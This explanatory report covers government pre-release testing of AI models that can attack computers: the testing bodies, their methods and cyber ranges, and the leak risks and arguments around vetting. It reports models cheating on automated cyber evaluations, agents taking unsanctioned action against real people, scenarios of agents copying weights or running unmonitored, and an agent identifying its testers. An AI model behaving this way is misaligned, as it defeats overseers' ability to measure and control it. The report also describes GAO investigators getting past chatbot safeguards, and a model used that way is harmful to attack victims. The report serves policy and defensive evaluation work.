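# Government vetting of cyber-capable AI models and the risk of leaks and misuse

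## What government vetting of cyber-capable AI involves

In government vetting of cyber-capable AI, public bodies test AI models that can attack computers. Testing usually starts before the developer releases the model, and in the United States and Britain it takes place under voluntary agreements with developers. The testers assess how much the model would help a criminal or a hostile state, and whether the developer's protections would hinder them. They can't determine either from a written description, so someone outside the company has to use the model, often in a version without the protections that customers will get.

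Vetting also creates risks, because each person with access to a model could lose it, pass it on or abuse it, and a test leaves behind accounts, machines and reports that somebody has to guard. So far the best-known leak of a restricted model came through a company's contractor, not a government analyst. In April 2026 a handful of outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer Anthropic had offered only to selected companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one of the group worked as a third-party contractor for Anthropic. The case is weak evidence for or against the safety of government vetting. The lack of a public example of a government leak is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a leak from a classified laboratory might never reach the newspapers.

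### Models, weights and safeguards

A cyber-capable model can find software flaws, write working exploits or carry out several steps of a network intrusion. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of that mistake. Finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills, which testers can measure separately. In ExploitBench, one of the tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model is given a vulnerability, and its score depends on whether it can build a complete exploit.

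Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", with some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for decades. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet patched is called a zero-day. The count comes from Anthropic, and developers benefit from looking powerful, but the company did keep the model from the public and work with a group of large companies to patch the flaws it had found. A list of such flaws helps defenders patch them, but it would also help attackers who obtained it first.

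A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. The developer adds safeguards: training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), monitoring, and controls on accounts. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. The platforms refused requests, removed information from answers and suspended accounts. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators still got past the protections on all four in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, so the tests show that safeguards can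 fail but don't establish how often.

Most people use a model by connecting to the developer's servers, where the weights are kept, so the developer can record or block exchanges and close accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without these controls or the developer's classifiers, which run on the developer's machines, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Refusal training is part of the weights, but someone who has them can train it away.

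The value of a stolen model depends partly on how capable the models are that anyone can lawfully download. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared closed models with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose developers publish the weights. On cyber tasks, these two performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. By these figures, keeping a new model's weights secret protects a lead of months, which can still matter a good deal if defenders use that time to patch their systems.

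### The testing bodies

In the United States, the work centres on a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name while keeping most of its duties, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By mid-October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has issued an executive order to that effect; *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's hurry to comply. Documents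 from before this latest name change use CAISI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. In Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says the centre lacks the staff and computing power of the large companies. It therefore has good reason to borrow people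 and machines from elsewhere, which increases the number of people who must keep sensitive information secret.

Who will receive the centre's results is also unsettled. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relied on a report by the news site The Information.

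The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects electronic intelligence and protects government communications. It has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), although the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is responsible for protecting the country's computer infrastructure, so it is a natural agency to tell about flaws that need patching.

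UK AISI, a directorate of the British science ministry, was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is the best-funded government body that regularly tests leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

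The weakness showed in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it was the second such refusal for Anthropic within a month. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In an interview in The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he did not promise that the arrangement would last, saying that a country that depends on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is.

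### From the 2024 agreements to those of May 2026

The American arrangement began on 29 August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies, and NIST lists a joint test by the two institutes among the results.

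On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed governments, banks and utilities over the preceding month, and the White House was considering a formal review of new models. A government spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's older partnerships continued under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre said it had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That total includes assessments done after release, and the centre did not say how many of the evaluations concerned hacking.

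According to the same announcement, developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that they do this because testers want to see what a model can do without restraints. If a model refuses a request, testers cannot tell whether it could have carried it out. Evaluators from across the government may take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST did not say whether testers use these models over a connection or hold copies. That is probably the largest gap in the public record for judging the risk of leaks, because testers who work over a connection have no copy of the weights that could leak.

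The programme has since become more specific about hacking. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing hacking ability in August 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber ability.

### What can escape

Four things can leak from such a test: usable access, model weights, findings and test materials. They differ in who can use them and whether anyone can undo the leak.

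Usable access is the ability to send requests to the model. It leaks when someone else obtains a tester's login or open session. The outsiders who used Mythos had this kind of access. A developer can revoke the access once it notices, so the damage depends on how long that takes and which version of the model the outsiders can use. A login to a version with reduced safeguards is far more useful to an attacker than a customer account.

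Once an insider has copied a model's weights, the organization can fire that person and secure its systems, but a rival who obtains the copy can still run the model.

Tests produce findings that range from scores to unpatched flaws and weaknesses in safeguards, and these can help attackers as well as defenders. Narayan said in October 2026 that two British government pilots had used advanced AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Until those are patched, the list needs about as much protection as the model. The GAO left the prompts that had defeated the four chatbots out of its public report. Some findings are sensitive even in outline, so the government has to warn people without revealing too much. Late in 2026 the NSA told operators of military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption, after AI companies had privately reported unknown weaknesses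 in present systems. An official would not name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, and the nature of the weaknesses remained unclear. A joint statement by the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office played down any immediate and widespread threat.

Test materials are the questions, practice networks and answer keys. If they leak, the questions can end up in models' training data, leaving a government with scores it cannot trust. In a cyber test, the answer key may also contain a working exploit. As a precaution, the company Scale AI kept the 600 questions it wrote for DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with CAISSI, away from the models. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy work, explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit"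 to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do well on familiar questions without having the general skill.

### How harm follows

Theft and leaks are the obvious risks. An outsider could break in, or an insider could leak something deliberately or by accident, for example by leaving a laptop on a train.

Deliberate misuse by an authorised person is harder to detect because nothing has to leave the building. A bank clerk who looks up a former partner's account, for example, uses a real password on a system he is entitled to open. An alleged case at OpenAI is partly similar. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of one of the company's engineers, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* describes a court filing alleging that he also used an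 employee AI tool to look up internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The charges are unproven and concern a company employee, but a government would have to worry about similar conduct by its own analysts, since a background check and a valid login would not have stopped what prosecutors describe.

AI can cause accidents without anyone intending harm. The risk comes mostly from agents, which are models with software tools that let them act on their own over many steps. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary recommendations, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The definition excludes events in which an attacker planted the instruction. The National Law Review's *When the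 AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a commentary by lawyers, describes the AI system as the source of such an incident, whereas the computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

In practice the routes can overlap. The three agencies want testers to guard against, among other things, an agent that copies model weights or runs a model where nobody is monitoring it. If that happened during a test, it would be both an accident and a leak, even though no person had taken the file.

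## How government analysts test a model's ability to attack computers

Leaks and accidents can both happen during a test, and the risk changes from one stage to the next. Usually, the developer supplies a version of the model and analysts connect it to tools. The model then attempts isolated exercises before it tries to attack a simulated network, and the analysts score what it did. Most of the public detail comes from the UK because UK AISI publishes its methods and many of its results, while its American counterpart has stopped publishing research.

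### The version the developer supplies

Testers want a version of the model with reduced safeguards because refusals reveal little about ability. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But when UK AISI later had both models attack the same simulated network with their cyber safeguards disabled, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

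Refusals also depend on who is asking. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, so the same model may help one customer with a request and refuse another. Testers still want to know how well the refusals hold up, which requires a separate test with the safeguards on. Results from a reduced-safeguard version show what someone could do after stealing the weights or defeating the protections, rather than what an ordinary customer gets.

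### Connecting the model to tools

A language model only produces text, so analysts run it inside a program called a scaffold, which carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. A typical example is the original scaffold for *The Last Ones*, a simulated company network built by UK AISI. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a standard "ReAct-style" agent, which alternates between reasoning about the next step and taking it. The agent had the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with a large collection of hacking software. A long attack generates more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold also condenses the earlier part of the record as the run goes on.

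Analysts measure computing effort in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and they cap the number it may use, which affects its score. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it compares models on its short exercises. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. Without the cap, the same model also solved the sixth on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

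Evaluators call their efforts to draw out a model's ability "elicitation", which includes giving it better tools and instructions and larger budgets. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers stopped too soon. AISI acknowledges that its low cap and simple scaffold lead it to underestimate what models can do, but it keeps them so that results stay comparable over time, a reason that doesn't apply to attackers. Thorough elicitation also creates a security risk, because a good scaffold attached to a model without safeguards is close to a finished attack tool. Someone who stole both the scaffold and a tester's login would need to do much less work to mount an attack.

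### Isolated exercises

The first exercises are usually "capture the flag" challenges, which human hackers also use for practice. The model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. In one comparison, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest suited a technically minded beginner, such as a data analyst, and the hardest required deep knowledge of cybersecurity. The tasks included web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

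No model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The institute also converts success rates into a "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Task length means how long the task takes a human expert. Analysts timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than this trend predicted. How much better is hard to say, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even under the token cap, so the tests could not show the limit of its ability.

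Harder capture-the-flag puzzles would solve only part of the problem, because a real intrusion takes many dependent steps across several machines, and an early mistake can make every later step fail. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, also criticised capture-the-flag tests for being unrealistic and for representing defensive monitoring poorly. His team had begun building its own networks instead.

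### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. In The Last Ones, the model begins with access to a small company's network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software. UK AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Counting steps gives a model credit for partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the steps into nine milestones to track progress against the number of tokens used.

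In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI drew no firm conclusion from this failure about the model's skill with industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

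In May AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, or later saved version, of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The two Mythos results complicate vetting before release, because a government may test one checkpoint and the developer may ship another. AISI says its estimates can change meaningfully with later iterations of the same model.

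Automatic scoring can also mislead. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a scoring program will record a success even if the model came across an answer that someone left on a test machine. Analysts therefore have to read the transcripts, which is slow because the transcript of one run can be tens of millions of tokens long. AISI has released software to help analysts read them.

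### How little ten runs settle

Suppose that a model has a fixed probability *p* of finishing a range and that its runs are independent. The probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs is then

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. One can turn this round and ask which values of *p* fit an observed result. The exact 95% interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every *p* for which a result at least as high as the observed one and a result at least as low each have a probability of 2.5% or more. For three successes in ten runs, it extends from about 7% to 65%. The table applies the same calculation to the other results, including those from Zero Energy, a harder range that UK AISI reported on in December.

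| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra (December) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
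| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Chance could easily account for the rise from three successes to six between the two Mythos checkpoints. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, shows that two equally good models would split nine successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint probably was better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, but the scores on The Last Ones aren't enough to show that.

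The width of the interval matters less for judging danger, because one clean success shows that a model can complete the attack, and an attacker may be able to try again. Even if the chance of success per run were only 7%, the bottom of the April interval, ten independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, the failed attempts might alert defenders.

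The intervals reflect only the chance variation between repeated runs on the same network. Running a model against The Last Ones more times doesn't show analysts how it would perform on networks they haven't built.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no route planted for the attacker to find.

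The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows account systems for its corporate, management and research networks. The model starts on a Kali Linux machine without a login and has to obtain the password hash of the research network's chief administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can often use in place of the password. The analysts gave the models only this goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

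According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while the older model's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The cost would hardly deter an attacker who had the model without its safeguards.

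A mistake in the range's router also let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but not of whether they can get in. In the next version, UK AISI intends to test models starting inside the network separately from models starting outside it. It ran all the evaluations with the internet off, which matters because agents in an earlier cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

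### What a simulated network leaves out

The largest omission from these tests is an active defender. The Last Ones had none, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team watched the network or responded to the intrusion. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would have given such a team considerable time to notice the intrusion. UK AISI's tests can't show whether it would have done so, or whether a model that expected to be watched would have behaved more quietly.

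Other gaps are technical. The analysts turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the system, because it worked badly in the simulation. This may have made the models' task easier, since they were trying to obtain login secrets. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the fictional company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security, according to AISI's technical report.

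Not every difference between the test and a real attack weakens the result. Real networks often contain forgotten machines and old software, which Zero Energy lacked. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He estimated that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks unaided. That seems a fair reading, since the range supports a claim about poorly monitored networks, which are common.

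### The NSA and the classified systems

A test on real systems would avoid many of these problems. US Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, described one at a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, Warner said Mythos had broken into "almost all" of the government's classified systems in hours rather than weeks.

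Warner's remark is a second-hand account of a classified test, made in passing to people who had not run it. The hearing was about innovation and affordability. The official notice, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from a technology trade association, the Hudson Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and the research group AI Now. None came from the NSA, and the notice does not include a transcript.

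Twelve days later, an unnamed US official confirmed part of the story. Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems during a red-team test, an authorised exercise in which testers play the attacker, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. The test ran under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for finding and fixing flaws in critical software. The official also said that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). This is a much weaker claim than Warner's.

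The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press. Nobody has said publicly how many systems the testers examined, how serious the flaws were, what access the model had at the start or how much people helped it. Without those details, readers can't calculate a success rate or compare the result with those from The Last Ones or Zero Energy. Agencies normally keep classified networks apart from the internet, so the model presumably started with access that an outside attacker would first have to gain.

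More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders signed a letter asking the administration to lift a directive that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them said they regularly used other models for security audits, so they speak from experience, though their wish to end the restriction may have influenced their assessment. Their claim doesn't contradict Warner's account. If both are true, several other models could have found the same holes, and the classified systems would be at greater risk than if only Mythos could find them.

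### What a test leaves behind

After the last run, the testers still hold material that they have to protect or destroy:

- Credentials for the model, such as logins and access keys, which somebody has to cancel.
- Logs of everything the model wrote and did. The log of a successful run is a worked example of an attack. Logs and other traces can also expose the testers. When UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off environment on its research platform, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research, according to AISI.
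- Exploits and tools that the model built along the way. Some work only on the practice network, but others may work on any machine with the same software.
- Flaws in real products. While testing GPT-6 Astra, the security company Irregular found previously unknown vulnerabilities in mobile devices and widely used software, including a database system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* omits the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in systems that people use.
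- Scores, with the settings that produced them. These can tell a thief which model is worth stealing and how much computing power it needs. In the American programme, a leaked set of scores could also help an outsider guess where the classified threshold lies.

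## The case for testing before release

A test leaves so much behind that somebody could steal that governments need a good reason to run one before the public has the model at all. The case for doing so rests on five claims:

1. Some models add materially to what attackers can do.
2. A release is hard to reverse.
3. An early look gives defenders time to prepare.
4. Governments know things that developers don't, such as how classified systems work and which methods hostile states use.
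5. A developer should not be the sole judge of its own product.

Any developer has reason to hold a model back for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because the model is dangerous, its release is permanent and the extra time is valuable. The only reasons to involve a government are the government's knowledge and the developer's conflict of interest.

### What attackers have gained so far

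GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by Congress's auditor, published on 20 November, describes two real attacks. In February 2026 a hacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack and reportedly compromised several devices. The hacker already had stolen passwords, and the devices lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second check besides the password, often a code sent to a phone. In June investigators found a laboratory built to make malware harder to detect. AI agents there searched security research for new attack techniques, tried them against security products and reported the results.

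GAO drew both cases from industry reports. The February hacker exploited gaps that a patient amateur could have exploited by hand, so AI probably increased the scale of the attack more than the hacker's skill. The AI services were already on sale, and it's hard to imagine a pre-release test that would have blocked their release because they could help with stolen passwords. The June case is better evidence for testing before release, because the agents did work that normally takes a trained specialist.

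CISA has since warned that attackers are using AI agents against federal agencies and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. In *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because it reduces the time and expertise an attack requires. They say that with investment, defenders may later gain the advantage.

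A sceptic could object that models still need a person to run the attack. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report said that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks alone, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end to end cyberattacks without humans*. That was reasonable at the time, but two months later Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, and by December GPT-6 Astra had solved a much harder range in every completed run. Nobody was defending either network, so the objection still has some force for well-guarded targets. Both GAO and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) point out that the field has no widely accepted method of measuring offensive ability, so there is no agreed way to settle the matter.

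### The marketing objection

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Altman runs a direct competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence by itself. But the security writer Bruce Schneier also described the company's restricted programme as a public-relations move in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, as is commonly believed, and he objected to Anthropic's withholding the details.

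Some of the figures support the sceptics. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model had found one vulnerability in it. According to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, the model had reported five, but three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers agreed on that label for only 51.3%. Garrity's employer sells data about vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's own figures also show that the model overrated severity. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed 91% as real flaws but only 62% as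 serious ones.

Independent measurements still show a large gain in ability. UK AISI called Mythos Preview a step up over previous frontier models. In ExploitBench, NIST and UK AISI gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On average, the most capable models turned 20 of them into exploits that could run any code on the target, the most severe outcome. Carnegie Mellon University developed the benchmark, but Anthropic says it supported the work, so the test is less independent than it might seem.

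The best-known defensive result comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its engineers fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, compared with 22 from an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. The two searches may have differed in effort, so the comparison doesn't show that one model is twelve times better. It is also unclear how serious the flaws were. The official notice credited Claude with only three of more than 40 separately catalogued flaws, so many of the 271 were probably minor, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*. Mozilla, however, wrote that a single such bug would have been a red alert in 2025. It also said that an elite human researcher could have found all of them.

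Schneier was writing about finding flaws, which Anthropic concedes many public models can do in large numbers, whereas ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit them. Even at attacking networks, other models soon joined Mythos. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, according to NIST. The marketing objection therefore weakens the claim that one company has a uniquely dangerous model more than the claim that the leading models help attackers. It is also an odd argument against government testing, since anyone who suspects Anthropic of exaggerating should want someone else to check.

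### What a release makes permanent

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A company that keeps the weights private can still withdraw the model.

This complicates the case for vetting, because the developers in the American programme mostly keep the weights of their strongest models private, so they can undo a release more easily than developers who publish theirs. But withdrawing a model does not undo all the harm. An attacker who used it for a week keeps the exploits it wrote and any data it helped to steal, and the developer may not learn of the misuse until later. These lasting effects justify a short delay before releasing a closed model if the suspected ability is serious, but hardly the caution appropriate to published weights.

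### Thirty days and the defenders' head start

The American review can last up to 30 days. To see what defenders could do in that time, suppose a model finds a serious flaw on the first day and the software's maintainers learn of it immediately. Maintainers take two weeks on average to write a patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. Organisations that use the software then have to install the patch. The telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a yearly study of data breaches, put the median time to patch a flaw fully at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

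If organisations install a patch at a steady rate, and half have done so after 43 days, the share that has installed it *t* days after it appears is

1 − 2^(−t/43).

The table applies this to a 30-day review and to the time before a freely downloadable model catches up, which UK AISI put at four to seven months. Every row except the first sets aside two weeks for writing the patch.

| Head start | Days left to install the patch | Share protected |
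|---|---|---|
| 30 days, patch already exists | 30 | 38% |
| 30 days, new flaw | 16 | 23% |
| 4 months (120 days), new flaw | 106 | 82% |
| 7 months (210 days), new flaw | 196 | 96% |

The real shares are probably lower. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, so the median of 43 days presumably covers only flaws that were eventually fixed. The calculation also allows no time to check whether a finding is genuine. In May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed serious flaws to anyone who could fix them. The software industry customarily waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch appears, and both periods are longer than the review.

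Thirty days is most useful when the people who find a flaw can also fix it and release the fix themselves. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Customers of Anthropic's security product, repairing their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. This shows that defenders can do a good deal without early access to a restricted model.

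Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they can get little done in a month. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. By 22 May the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to its dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Over those five months, it reported between six and seven new flaws for each additional patch it knew of. Anthropic probably misses some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them, but Garrity also found an overcount. In September the dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while the company's detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift in the company's support from finding flaws to getting them fixed, which seems the right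 response.

A review gives defenders no head start if only government analysts see the model. Mozilla could repair Firefox because Anthropic had given it access, and a classified test would not have helped Mozilla if the results had stayed secret. Giving defenders more time is therefore a reason to share the model or its findings with selected defenders, which a developer can do without a government. Sharing more widely also makes a leak more likely.

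### The lag of open-weight models

The estimate of four to seven months comes from UK AISI's tests of two Chinese models with published weights. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short exercises as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short exercises and did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it had fewer networks than exercises. It also cautions that the estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

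If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, comparable open models would have appeared between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, provided mixed evidence in July. It finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, but in ExploitBench it produced no exploit that could run any code on the target.

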